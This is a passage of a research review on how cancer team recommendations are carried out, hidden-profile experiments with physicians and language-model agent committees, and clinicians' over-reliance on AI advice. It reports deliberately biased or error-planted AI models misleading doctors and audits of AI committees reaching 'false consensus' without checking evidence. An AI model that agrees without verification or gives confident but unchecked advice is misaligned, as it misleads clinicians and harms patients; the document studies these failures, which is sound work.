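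In their own study of 1,813 cases at a Japanese university hospital, Ichikawa and colleagues compared only whether the meeting recommended radiotherapy and whether the patient had it. The two differed in 124 cases, or 7%. (The paper's abstract gives 142, apparently a misprint.) The meeting recommended radiotherapy in 1,205 cases, and in 102 of these, or 8.5%, the patient did not have it. The method can't detect other changes. If the team advised surgery alone and the patient had chemotherapy instead, the case would count as implemented.

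A long treatment can also go off plan at more points than a short one. In the German series reported in *Guideline adherence and implementation of tumor board therapy recommendations*, patients with gastrointestinal cancers received the recommended surgery in 86% of cases, but only 54% of chemotherapy went entirely as the board had advised. A surgeon can finish an operation in a day, while chemotherapy lasts for months and patients may have to stop because of side effects.

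The most striking exception to these rates is a Dutch study, *Treatment decision‐making during outpatient clinic visit of patients with esophagogastric cancer* (Luijten, Brom and colleagues, 2022). It found that treatment matched the team's proposal in 97% of cases of potentially curable cancer of the oesophagus or stomach. However, that figure compares broad types of treatment, and 181 patients who were supposed to have chemotherapy or chemoradiation before surgery but went straight to the operation still counted as matches. On a finer comparison in the same paper, treatment differed from the proposal in 12% of oesophageal and 10% of stomach cancers.

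The Dutch result is still important after that correction, because almost no patients moved between curative treatment and palliative care, the change that affects survival most. In these hospitals, the meeting had in effect decided between the two before the patient came to the clinic.

### Corrections and failures

Bortot, Targato and colleagues (2022), in *Multidisciplinary Team Meeting Proposal and Final Therapeutic Choice in Early Breast Cancer*, looked directly at the moment when plans change. They followed 291 women in Udine, Italy, from the team meeting to the first consultation with an oncologist, typically two weeks later. The plan for drug treatment changed in 46 cases (15.8%). Their reasons look quite different from those in the other studies:

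| Study | Not carried out | Patient's or family's choice | Treating doctor's decision | Death or change in illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raine and colleagues, London area | 22% | 15% | No separate category | 7% |
| Hollunder and colleagues, Bonn | 8% | 37% | 24% | 26% (deaths only) |
| Ichikawa and colleagues, Japan | 7% | 27% | 30% | 36% |
| Bortot and colleagues, Udine | 16% | 13% | 87% | No separate category |

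*The last three columns give shares of the departures, so rows do not add up to 100% where there were other reasons. For London, they cover only the 355 decisions that the records showed had not gone ahead.*

The Bonn and Japanese results differ partly because the researchers label cases differently. If a patient becomes too weak for treatment, the Bonn researchers record a doctor's decision, while the Japanese researchers might record disease progression. It would be better to sort the cases by whether the team would have changed its recommendation if it had known what the doctor knew when changing the plan. If so, the doctor's change was a correction. Whether the meeting also failed depends on whether somebody could have supplied the missing fact in time.

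The simplest case is a change in the disease. If the cancer spreads after the meeting, the old plan no longer fits and the doctor should replace it. Nobody has made a mistake, unless a long wait for treatment let the disease advance.

When the missing fact was already available, the team made a mistake in the meeting and the doctor corrected it afterwards. A cancer doctor told Raine's group that the team sometimes knew too little about a patient's other illnesses and only later "found that actually the patient's not fit for a particular treatment". Few such cases are recorded. Hollunder and colleagues report that doctors made 28% of their changes because missing data had led the team to an inappropriate recommendation. That is about 21 cases, or fewer than 1% of all the recommendations they checked. In the London study, seven decisions were not carried out because the patient had an illness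 that the team had failed to discuss.

These counts are probably too low. Readers can't tell from a note like "too frail for chemotherapy" whether the patient became frail last week or had been frail for years. The Udine changes also suggest that the counts are too low. About nine in ten made the treatment lighter, for example by dropping chemotherapy and keeping hormone treatment. Women over 70 had more than twice the odds of a change, and the odds also rose with the burden of other illnesses. Bortot and colleagues think the oncologists learned about these illnesses when they examined the patients.

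They may be right, but their data don't establish it. The oncologist in the clinic had not always attended the meeting, so some changes could reflect a difference of opinion about the same facts. When the researchers considered all the factors together, only an intermediate value of Ki-67, a marker of how fast the tumour's cells are dividing, still predicted a change. Only 14 patients had such a value. Plans could plausibly change more often in borderline cases, where doctors can reasonably disagree about chemotherapy.

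Ichikawa and colleagues report that, in a British study by Blazeby and colleagues, treatment differed from the team's decision in 15.1% of cases of upper digestive tract cancer. Other health problems accounted for 44% of these differences, the patient's choice for 34% and new clinical information for 20%.

A hospital should never treat a patient's refusal as a failure of implementation to be eliminated. A competent adult may decline an operation that every specialist favours. The meeting may still have been a waste of time if the patient had told a nurse a week earlier that he would not accept surgery. A hospital could reduce refusals, and so improve its implementation rate, by finding out patients' wishes sooner, which would be good, or by putting pressure on patients, which would be bad.

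The doctor's disagreement is the hardest cause to judge. If a surgeon learns nothing new and simply prefers surgery, the patient loses the benefit of having several specialties consider the case. This worry is plausible, as Ichikawa and colleagues cite a survey on early prostate cancer in which 93% of urologists tended to recommend removing the prostate, while 72% of radiation oncologists thought surgery and external radiotherapy were equivalent.

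In their own data, the most common reason for not following a recommendation was "clinician's opinion", which accounted for 37 of 124 cases. Departures were more common when the presenting doctor had brought several options that included radiotherapy (14.6%) than when radiotherapy was part of a single proposed plan (6.1%). Perhaps doctors reconsidered cases where the choice had been close. We can't tell whether they had good reason to from a record that lists only "clinician's opinion".

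### The patient who is not in the room

A plan can also go ahead when it should have changed, and an audit that only checks whether plans were carried out will not detect this. The best evidence of how it happens is in *Multidisciplinary team decision-making in cancer and the absent patient* (2016). Hamilton, Heaven and colleagues observed 35 meetings and 37 clinics at three head and neck cancer centres in the north of England, and interviewed 20 patients and nine staff. Treatment for these cancers can permanently damage speech or swallowing, so the best choice depends heavily on what the patient cares about.

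The patients did not attend the meetings, so members put together what the researchers call an "evidential patient", a picture built from scans, test results and whatever else somebody mentioned. Small remarks could strongly influence the discussion. In one meeting, a surgeon described a man as "a very good 87", and the team then recommended the more aggressive treatment. The surgeon had met the patient, and the others had to rely on that description.

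*The Role of Comorbidity in Cancer Care Decision-Making in Multidisciplinary Teams* (Signal, Dew and colleagues, 2013) reports the same kind of influence in ten New Zealand meetings and calls it "encountered authority". The person who had met the patient, usually the patient's own specialist, had considerable power over the decision, especially when the team was weighing more than one treatment.

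Teams sometimes disagreed about which treatment was best, and many members thought the patient should not find out. For a 55-year-old man with tonsil cancer, some members wanted major surgery and others wanted chemotherapy with radiation. One surgeon asked whether they weren't supposed to give the patient a choice. A plastic surgeon and the nurse objected that hearing two opinions would confuse him, and the nurse said she had seen patients who could not make such a decision. Their concern for the patient isn't foolish, but if the experts disagree because they value survival and speech differently, the patient's own values could settle the matter.

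Even when patients hear about two treatments, the doctor's description can determine which one they choose. Hamilton and colleagues compare how two oncologists described radiotherapy to similar patients, both of whom formally had a choice. One told his patient that he would feel nothing during treatment, go home afterwards, and later have a sore throat and some trouble swallowing. The other stressed six weeks of daily journeys and warned that even swallowing saliva would become impossible.

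The doctors knew that choosing who would talk to the patient could be a way of choosing the treatment. In a discussion of whether a man should have radiotherapy after surgery, an oncologist who favoured it told the team, "if you want him treated, send him to me". If the team preferred observation, he said, it should send the man to a colleague.

Hamilton and colleagues studied three centres in one region and selected cases to develop their ideas, so they can't say how often any of this happens. According to NIHR Evidence, which summarises research for the public, a later paper from the same research reports that patients usually accepted the team's recommendation and were grateful for it. Their gratitude reassured the doctors that patients wanted firm advice, a pattern the researchers call a "cycle of paternalism".

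The Dutch clinics show how this could produce a very high implementation rate. Luijten and colleagues observed 26 consultations and found that some clinicians described every treatment option, while others described only the one they thought fitted best. One case manager said that the clinic discussed chemoradiation without surgery only if patients asked. Most patients in the focus groups said they hadn't felt they had a choice, because they wanted to be cured. One woman who did refuse surgery lived alone, had nobody to fall back on, and cared more about the quality of her life than its length.

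The 97% agreement may mean that the teams proposed what patients wanted, or that patients rarely heard of other options. Both are probably partly true. The focus groups can't show how much each explains, because they included only patients with curable tumours and left out those who had received palliative treatment.

Recording patients' preferences before the meeting would help, but Hamilton and colleagues argue that this isn't enough. People facing a life-threatening illness often don't have settled preferences about treatments they have only just heard of. They work out what they want by talking, and their answer depends partly on how someone describes the options. A note in the file such as "prefers radiotherapy" may record the patient's reaction to one oncologist's description.

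### What an AI committee would repeat

An AI committee that receives only the biomedical record will repeat the hospital team's omissions. The Udine study suggests that if the record understates how frail a patient is, the committee will recommend too much treatment more often than too little, particularly for older people. Researchers could test this by giving the committee only what the hospital team had in cases like those 46 and seeing whether it recommended the team's plan or the oncologist's. If it agreed with the team, that would support the idea that the record lacked the decisive facts. The team probably overlooked facts in the record if the committee agreed with the oncologist instead. In a second run, the committee would also receive the oncologist's notes from the consultation.

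No member of an AI committee has met the patient, so encountered authority can't arise among the agents. This removes a source of both bias and knowledge. The surgeon's judgement that a man was "a very good 87" may have been an excuse for aggressive treatment or the most useful thing anyone said. But if the referring doctor writes such a phrase in the file, every agent will read it, and none will have their own impression of the patient to check it against.

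Disagreement could be even less visible in an AI committee than in Hamilton and colleagues' clinics, where team members hid their differences to spare patients confusion. MedAgents returns a single letter, so a divided committee can give the same answer as a united one. A developer could fix this by having the system also present the rejected option and the arguments for it. The wording would still need care, because a language model can describe radiotherapy as one-sidedly as an oncologist can.

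### When clinicians accept wrong advice

In hospitals, the doctor who sees the patient after the meeting provides much of the protection against a poor recommendation. That doctor could also catch an AI committee's mistakes, but only if willing to overrule it. Experiments on AI advice give reason to doubt that doctors would be willing to do so.

The best-known experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), predates the use of chatbots in such studies. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians in the United States written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers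 also built deliberately biased models, including one that always diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and advice from these models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points.

Some clinicians also saw an explanation, a chest X-ray highlighting the areas that had influenced the model. A biased model's highlights could fall on areas unrelated to the diagnosis, which should have been a warning. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference from the group without explanations could easily be due to chance.

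Newer work with language models gives a similar result. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a small randomised trial with doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. All the doctors could consult advice from ChatGPT on six cases, but for half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the doctors who received sound advice. Training in the limits of AI was evidently not enough to protect them from the errors.

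These trials compare groups, so they don't show how often doctors abandoned a correct answer. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues measured this more directly in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024). They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate.

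None of these experiments reproduces the consultation after a team meeting. The participants worked from written cases or images, so they had no patient to question and their mistakes harmed nobody. A doctor who hears that a patient can't travel to hospital every day has a reason to reject six weeks of daily radiotherapy, and may find it easier to overrule the software. But a doctor with a full waiting room may never ask about travel if the recommendation already looks complete.

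Over-reliance would also distort the measure that Raine and colleagues used, the implementation rate. If clinicians stopped questioning an AI committee, the rate would approach 100%. A hospital might take this as proof of good advice, because the rate should also rise when recommendations improve. To tell whether the advice had improved or doctors had stopped checking it, the hospital would need to count how often doctors changed recommendations that were wrong.

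A trial could build such cases from the reasons reported in the implementation studies. Each doctor would receive a committee's recommendation that fits the written record, then interview an actor playing the patient. The actor would mention a serious illness or a firm objection only if the doctor asked about health or wishes. Some doctors would read that the advice came from a single model, and others that five specialist agents had all agreed on it. The researchers would record whether the doctor asked and whether the answer changed the plan. If doctors who read about a unanimous committee asked fewer questions, the appearance of teamwork would be weakening a check that hospital teams depend on, the doctor's own questioning of the patient.

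## Physicians and language models given split case information

When nobody in a meeting mentions an important fact, an observer usually can't tell whether anybody knew it. To avoid this problem, psychologists give some facts to every member of a group and others to only one member, then record which facts come up and what the group decides. Researchers have run such experiments on students, doctors and, more recently, language models.

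### The hidden profile

The task is hardest when the facts form a hidden profile, in which the shared facts favour a wrong option and members can identify the right one only by pooling their unshared facts. Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced this kind of task in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. They asked 228 students, in groups of four, to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four of each.

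When every student read the complete profiles, 67% preferred A before the discussion, and 15 of 18 groups (83%) chose him. In another version, each student read only two of A's eight good points but all four of his bad ones, and all four of B's good points but only one of B's bad ones. Most students then preferred B. The four students in each group had different pairs of A's good points, so together they had all eight. Each student needed to mention only those two facts for the group to see that A was best.

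Only 7 of 38 groups (18%) chose A across the two versions with split facts. In one version, the descriptions favoured B, and his support rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after. In the other, half of each group read descriptions that favoured B and half read descriptions that favoured C. Stasser and Titus had expected this disagreement to bring out more facts, but these groups chose A no more often. The students even knew from the instructions that others might have different information.

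Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact he or she knows. A fact that only one member knows then comes up 30% of the time. A fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time, because all four omit it only 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). This should apply equally to AI agents that mention only some of what they know, since it doesn't depend on fatigue, rank or any other human trait.

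Other causes have more to do with human behavior. Members tend to argue for the option they already prefer, so facts against it go unmentioned. *The Collective Preference for Shared Information* adds that people may judge one another as more capable when they hear something they already know. Groups can choose badly even without conflicting interests. In the experiment in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, payments gave members a common goal, but groups still chose the inferior option most of the time.

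Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles in a 2012 meta-analysis. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were split among members than when every member had all of them. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in the same meta-analysis, decision quality correlated at 0.56 with how much of the unshared information the group pooled, but at only 0.25 with how much the discussion focused on it, so mentioning a fact seems to matter more than dwelling on it.

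People often miss the best option even after all the facts are shared. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave participants partial information about a hiring decision, then had them read the record of a discussion in which every fact came out. The participants still hardly ever found the best candidate. Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate that almost half of all groups would fail because members judge new facts by whether they fit their initial preference. They also describe an experiment in which 40% of groups found the best option when they exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7% when they exchanged preferences first.

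### Doctors with different parts of a case

*Diagnosing groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1996) gave teams of three physicians two invented cases to diagnose. All three physicians received some of the facts, and each received a share of the rest. The physicians were more likely to discuss the shared facts and brought them up earlier, even though their training in collecting facts about a patient might be expected to help them do better than students.

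The order in which members share information matters in a hospital meeting, where the average discussion may last less than three minutes. If members start with what everyone knows and the chair moves on once a plan looks reasonable, a fact known only to the nurse may never come up.

Team leaders partly made up for the bias. They repeated much more case information than the other physicians, and repeated unshared facts at a steadily increasing rate as the discussion went on. Larson and colleagues interpret this as leaders managing the team's information. Status may also help, since *The Collective Preference for Shared Information* suggests that leaders and experts don't need to win approval by repeating what everyone knows.

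Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998) found in a second paper, *Diagnosing groups*, that three-physician teams made more accurate diagnoses when they pooled more unshared facts, but pooling more shared facts made no difference. Leaders were more likely than other members to ask questions. Repeating facts affected the bias in a team's diagnoses but not their accuracy. A chair who only repeats what others have said may therefore help less than one who draws out new facts.

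Christensen, Larson and colleagues made the task more like a hospital consultation in *Decision Making of Clinical Teams* (2000). They formed 24 teams, each with a resident (a doctor in specialist training), an intern (a newly qualified doctor) and a third-year medical student. Each member separately watched one of three versions of a video interview with an actor playing the patient. Each version contained some facts that the other two left out.

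In every case, members had some facts that appeared in only one version, but the diagnosis depended on these unshared facts in only half of the cases. Teams mentioned shared facts more often overall, and they gave wrong diagnoses significantly more often when the unshared facts were crucial. Because neglecting unshared facts does no harm when the diagnosis doesn't depend on them, a team could do so for months without anyone noticing.

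*Collective intelligence in medical decision-making*, a review of such studies, reports that participants' experience had no significant effect on accuracy, though 24 teams are too few to rule out a modest effect. Christensen and colleagues formed the teams for the experiment, whereas members of a real hospital team may know from long practice whom to ask. In *Collaborative medical decision making*, Christensen and Larson (1993) name members' awareness of one another's knowledge and the initial distribution of facts as the two main influences on what a team discusses.

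Real cases contain facts that only one person knows. *Zoom and its Discontents*, a paper on meetings in children's heart care, gives the patient's current wellbeing as an example. An intern interviewed for *Exploring reasoning mechanisms in ward rounds* said that junior doctors often know more of "the floor stuff about the patient", while consultants contribute understanding and experience. But not every missing fact is a hidden profile. *In Absentia*, a study of cancer meetings, mentions a case in which nobody present knew whether a procedure was already scheduled, so discussion could not have supplied the answer.

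### Four agents plan an evacuation

Li, Naito and Shirado adapted the method for language models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026). Their test, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks on subjects from healthcare to organisational planning. In one task, four agents act as leaders of a village threatened by a flood and must choose whether to send everyone to West City, East Town or North Hill.

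| Who knows | Fact |
|---|---|
| All four agents | West City is across a bridge, and its hotels are ready with supplies |
| All four agents | East Town is through a tunnel and offers shelter and volunteers |
| All four agents | North Hill has a driveway and walking trails, and a school that is usable but lacks privacy |
| All four agents | A mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill |
| Agent 1 only | The river is just below the bridge |
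| Agent 2 only | A dam upstream will release water in a minute |
| Agent 3 only | The supply truck was heading to the tunnel |
| Agent 4 only | A massive fire blocks the supply truck |

The shared facts make North Hill look like the worst choice. But the first two agents can rule out West City by combining their facts, because the river is already high and the water from the dam will flood the bridge. The other two can rule out East Town in the same way, because the truck was heading to the tunnel and a fire is blocking it. That leaves North Hill, where the driveway is still open. Each unshared fact means little by itself, and Agent 1 may find the river level reassuring because the bridge is still dry.

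The agents vote, discuss the problem in turns of one or two sentences, and vote again. Unlike Stasser and Titus, Li and colleagues did not warn the participants that others might have different information. They ran this task and two others with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and with people recruited online, who discussed the problem for 15 minutes in groups of four by text chat. (The chat format probably doesn't explain the people's failures. *Zoom and its Discontents* reports that, in the 2012 meta-analysis, groups communicating by computer shared unique facts and decided as well as groups meeting in person.)

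| Share of votes for the right option | People | GPT-4.1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Split facts, before discussion | 0.125 | 0.008 |
| Split facts, after discussion | 0.385 | 0.233 |
| All facts from the start | 0.604 | 0.733 |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts and worse when it had to get them from other agents. Discussion closed 54% of the gap between the first and last rows for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. In the evacuation task, an agent that picked one of the three places at random would be right a third of the time.

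Li and colleagues then ran all 65 tasks with 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. When the facts were split among agents, they voted for the right option after discussion 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67% after discussion and 98% with all the facts. Discussion did not improve GPT-5-Nano's accuracy. Larger models and models that reasoned better alone did not reliably do better in groups.

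The low scores before discussion partly reflect how Li and colleagues chose the tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of them, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents got right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own share. But they did not select tasks for poor results after discussion, so task selection does not explain the agents' failure to recover.

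Most of the 15 models date from 2025, and newer ones could do better, but a later result suggests that the problem remains. In *Consilience*, a study discussed below, the 2026 model DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right group answer in 95% of HiddenBench tasks when given all the facts, but in only 43% after ordinary discussion when the facts were split.

### Agents can use the facts but don't share them

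A group could fail because its members don't share their facts, or because they can't combine them afterwards. Li and colleagues separated these causes by making each agent reveal everything it knew in the first round. The proportion of correct votes rose from 0.037 to 0.926 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.173 to 0.982 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, so the agents could evidently combine the facts once they had them.

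| Change to the discussion | Number of tasks | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell agents that others may have different facts | 3 | 0.233 → 0.367 | Not reported |
| Tell agents to share all their information | 3 | 0.233 → 0.467 | Not reported |
| Make one of four agents a dissenter | 3 | 0.233 → 0.492 | 0.889 → 0.306 |
| Add a secretary who summarises each round | 18 | 0.037 → 0.241 | 0.173 → 0.713 |
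| Exchange facts and objections, then decide | 18 | 0.037 → 0.800 | 0.173 → 0.727 |
| Reveal every fact in the first round | 18 | 0.037 → 0.926 | 0.173 → 0.982 |

The starting scores in the last three rows are suspiciously low. GPT-4.1 scored 0.321 on all 58 four-agent tasks in the benchmark, but only 0.037 on these 18, 15 of which Li and colleagues had picked at random. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 0.550 on the whole benchmark. Random selection is unlikely to explain such large drops in both models, so the conditions probably differed. The gains may therefore be overstated, but the scores after full disclosure are still close to perfect.

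Telling agents to share everything worked much less well than making them do so. An agent told to share still has to decide what to put into one or two sentences. Later tests changed the instructions in other ways. *CollabSim* (2026) tells agents that other participants may have information they lack, much as Stasser and Titus warned their students. *BASIS* (2026) uses the HiddenBench tasks to test an instruction to consider what other agents might know or lack, then ask a targeted question or supply the missing evidence.

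After every round, the secretary, a dedicated agent, summarises all the facts disclosed so far. MDTeamGPT's lead physician does a similar job, with a useful separate heading for points that only one specialist raised. The weak result for GPT-4.1 suggests a limit to this design, because a summary can preserve a specialist's observation only after the specialist has shared it. The leaders of Larson's medical teams asked questions as well as repeating information.

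Longer discussions did not solve the problem. With GPT-4.1, the proportion of correct votes was 0.108 after five rounds, 0.233 after 15 and 0.133 after 20. Li and colleagues think the longest discussions reinforced a wrong consensus, but the results varied so much between runs that the drop may be due to chance.

Discussion helped GPT-4.1 less in larger groups, raising its score by 0.348 in groups of three, 0.250 in groups of four and only 0.006 in groups of seven. The decline was uneven, and Li and colleagues had only five tasks for each group size above four. The task design could also explain much of the decline. The instructions for generating the tasks require every hidden fact to be necessary, so each extra agent adds another fact that the group needs. If every agent has an 80% chance of mentioning its fact, groups of three will share all the facts 51% of the time, but groups of seven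 only 21% of the time. Adding a seventh doctor to a team meeting need not do the same harm, since that doctor may not hold an essential fact.

The results for dissent warn against assuming that one remedy suits every model. A single agent with instructions to take an adversarial stance more than doubled GPT-4.1's score, perhaps by interrupting an early consensus. The same change cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's score by about two-thirds. Gemini agents were already sharing what they needed on those three tasks, and the dissenter seems to have disrupted that. (Dissenting agents in medical systems are a separate subject.)

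The most practical remedy begins with two rounds in which each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Li and colleagues do not tell agents that any facts are private, or which ones are.

Asking for an objection suits these tasks particularly well because the hidden facts are mostly reasons against the leading option. It should also suit many medical cases. If a team is about to recommend chemotherapy, asking each member for a reason against it could reveal that the patient has heart disease. It might work less well if the missing fact favours a treatment that nobody has considered. Some of the benefit may also come simply from sharing more facts, since an agent that shares two facts per round discloses four over two rounds, about half of what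 an agent in the evacuation task has.

### A difference between people and models

Like people, language-model agents fail to mention unshared facts, but they seem much better at changing their answer once they hear them. GPT-4.1 scored almost perfectly when agents were forced to disclose what they knew, while Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's participants usually stuck with the wrong candidate even after reading all the information. If this difference is real, a form that makes every member list what they know should help an AI committee more than a hospital team.

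One possible reason is that the agents have no earlier position to defend. HiddenBench's prompt for the final vote includes the discussion but not the agent's first vote, so the agent may judge the case afresh, as the agents in MedAgents do. Giving agents a memory of their earlier votes might lead them to defend those votes, as people do.

The tasks differ too. Stasser and Titus deliberately chose a question of judgement, in which members weigh good points against bad ones and no single fact settles it. The evacuation is closer to a logic puzzle, where a flooded bridge rules out West City. Medicine has both kinds of question. An allergy can rule out a drug, but whether a frail 80-year-old should have major surgery is a matter of judgement. Near-perfect scores on HiddenBench are little evidence of how well agents would revise their views on questions like the second.

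### Software that decides who speaks

*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) puts a controller in charge of the discussion. After each message, every agent gives a probability for each option. The controller uses these probabilities and the transcript to calculate six numbers: the group's uncertainty, its disagreement, how much the last message repeated old information, how much new evidence it added, the length of the discussion, and a warning of premature consensus. The controller gives the warning when the group's probability for one option exceeds 70% early in the discussion and the last message added little evidence.

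The controller then chooses one of four requests. Two of them, to challenge the leading option or to explain a disagreement, go to the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's. The other two ask for new evidence and go to the agent that has spoken least, since it probably has the most information left to share. In the simplest version, fixed thresholds determine the choice. The controller never answers the question or supplies facts itself.

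Across 12 models, this rule-based version gave the right group answer in 83% of HiddenBench tasks, compared with 26% for agents speaking in a fixed order. It also scored 13 percentage points higher than agents that had all the facts and answered in a single step, without discussion. That comparison is uneven because the rule-based groups had many more steps in which to reason.

The comparison with ordinary discussion also has a problem, because the prompts differ. In *Consilience*, the prompts label each agent's private facts as "visible only to you" and tell agents to share relevant evidence. Babu and colleagues took their figures for ordinary discussion from the HiddenBench baseline, whose prompts do neither. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the labels. Their own tests make this more plausible, since average accuracy was 88% with all four requests and stayed above 83% whichever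 one they removed (removing the request to explain a disagreement made no difference). Choosing speakers by the controller's rules was also little better than taking turns. A fairer test would label the private facts in both conditions and change only the controller.

Babu and colleagues also offer a statistical guarantee. They score the state of the discussion after each possible request, and define a request's "regret" as the difference between its score and the best available one. They set the limit on regret at the *k*-th smallest regret from *n* earlier discussions, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the error rate they accept. With 19 earlier discussions and α = 0.1, *k* is 18. If the new discussion comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, the controller's choice has at least a 90% chance of staying within the limit. If the choice exceeds the limit, the controller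 switches to the request with the lowest regret.

Babu and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee covers the score, not the truth of the answer. A group can be confident, united and brief, and still be wrong. The check also requires many calls to the model, because the software has to try out every request before choosing one. With four agents and four requests, each turn takes at least 20 calls: four trial messages, each followed by four reports of belief. On the same 12 models, the rule-based controller averaged 82% without this step and 83% with it, so a hospital developer would have little reason to include it.

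Stopping a discussion too early can lower accuracy. In a test with one small model, Qwen3-8B, one controller ended discussions after about three messages, and they led to the right answer 64.5% of the time. Two other controllers that allowed nine or ten messages reached 82.75%. Three messages are too few for all four agents to speak. An AI committee that stops as soon as most agents agree could easily stop before every agent has spoken.

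Accuracy also depends on which model receives which facts. When Babu and colleagues assigned the same four models to different positions, changing the private facts each received, the rule-based controller's accuracy ranged from 88% to 97%. A developer who mixes models should therefore avoid giving essential facts to the weakest one.

Controlled discussion was less successful on a second set of tasks, in which agents represent travellers with different preferences and choose a holiday together. The best controller averaged 67%. Ordinary discussion reached 50% and agents with all the information only 37%, whereas on HiddenBench the agents with all the information did better than ordinary discussion. Giving a model all the facts evidently doesn't ensure that it will weigh them correctly.

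### Whether AI committees need to split the facts

MedAgents and MDTeamGPT give every specialist the same case text, so there is no hidden profile among their agents, and HiddenBench's 30.1% result does not estimate how often these systems fail. HiddenBench supports this design, because the same models did far better when each agent had all the facts. Dividing a short record among specialists merely to make the software resemble a hospital team introduces a problem that hospitals want to eliminate.

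Some systems have to split the facts among agents, and the right remedy depends on why. The split is easiest to fix when it arises because agents use separate tools. Suppose one agent runs software that reads scans, and the output lists both a lung tumour and an enlarged blood vessel. If the agent has instructions to comment on the tumour, it may pass on only that finding. The developer can solve this by copying the tool's full output into the discussion, which forces disclosure with almost no extra work.

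Separate records are harder to deal with. A family doctor's system may list an old drug reaction that the hospital's system lacks. The developer should merge the records before the committee starts if the law and the software allow it, but sometimes they don't. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) cites systems that keep knowledge in separate stores to protect privacy. One agent may have permission to read psychiatric notes that the others may not see, and forcing it to disclose them would defeat the purpose of the restriction. The other agents could instead ask it a narrow question, such as whether the notes contain a reason to avoid a particular drug, and it could answer without revealing the history behind the answer.

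A similar problem arises when a patient's record is too long to fit in one agent's context. Several agents can each read a part, but if they repeat everything to one another, the text is again too long. They have to choose what to share, and they may leave out a fact whose importance depends on something in another agent's part. The two-stage exchange is more promising here than a single round of summaries, because in the second round an agent can search its part again for reasons against the leading option.

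A hidden profile can also arise between an AI committee and the doctor who uses it, even if all the agents have read the same complete file. The doctor may know that the patient lives alone or has been losing weight since the last clinic letter, but not realise that this would change the recommendation. Before giving its final answer, the committee could name the option it favours and ask the doctor for any facts about the patient that count against that option.

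## An audit of 14,400 AI consultations

When all the agents in a committee read the same case, none can hold back a fact that the others lack. The committee can still reach a bad answer, and you can't tell from the answer alone where the discussion went wrong. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) therefore checked the discussions step by step in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*. They use "false consensus" to mean agreement that agents reach without independently checking the evidence. They first posted the paper in October 2025, and the current version covers newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

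### Six designs and 600 questions

Their method, MedAgentAudit, covers six committee designs:

| Design | How it reaches an answer |
|---|---|
| MedAgents | Specialist agents review a synthesiser's report until all agree |
| ColaCare | Agents with fixed roles review a synthesiser's conclusion, then a decision-maker answers |
| MAC | General medical experts discuss the case until a supervisor finds a consensus |
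| MDAgents | A moderator sends easy cases to one agent and harder ones to a group or several teams |
| HealthcareAgent | A general doctor analyses the case, and reviewers check ethics, emergencies and medical errors |
| ReConcile | Agents revise their answers after reading one another's, then vote, with confident votes counting more |

The questions come from six public datasets. MedQA has questions from the American medical licensing examination, PubMedQA has questions about what a research abstract shows, and MedXpertQA has harder specialist questions with ten answer options. The other three include images, with pathology images in PathVQA and X-rays and other scans in VQA-RAD and SLAKE.

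Zhu and colleagues drew 100 questions from each dataset and ran every question through all six designs with four models. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini-3-Flash answered both the text and image questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-3 answered only the text questions, and GLM-4.6V and Qwen-3VL only the image questions. In each run, one model played every agent.

The 14,400 consultations are 600 questions answered 24 times each. MDAgents classified about four in five of its questions as easy enough for a single agent, so several agents worked together in 12,451 of the 14,400 cases.

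### How the researchers counted failures

Zhu and colleagues first collected 3,600 discussion logs to work out what kinds of failure to look for. They used GPT-5.2 to find errors in 720 of them, with a quotation as evidence for each. Two clinicians merged the resulting lists into ten types of failure. Two clinical experts then independently labelled 360 further logs and found no new types. Their agreement was good, at 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But all the logs came from the same six designs, so a system that orders tests or talks to patients might fail in other ways.

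There were too many later discussions to read by hand, so Gemini-3-Flash audited them automatically. At set points in each discussion, it received the case, the exchange so far and the definition of one failure, and reported whether that failure had occurred. It did not influence the discussion.

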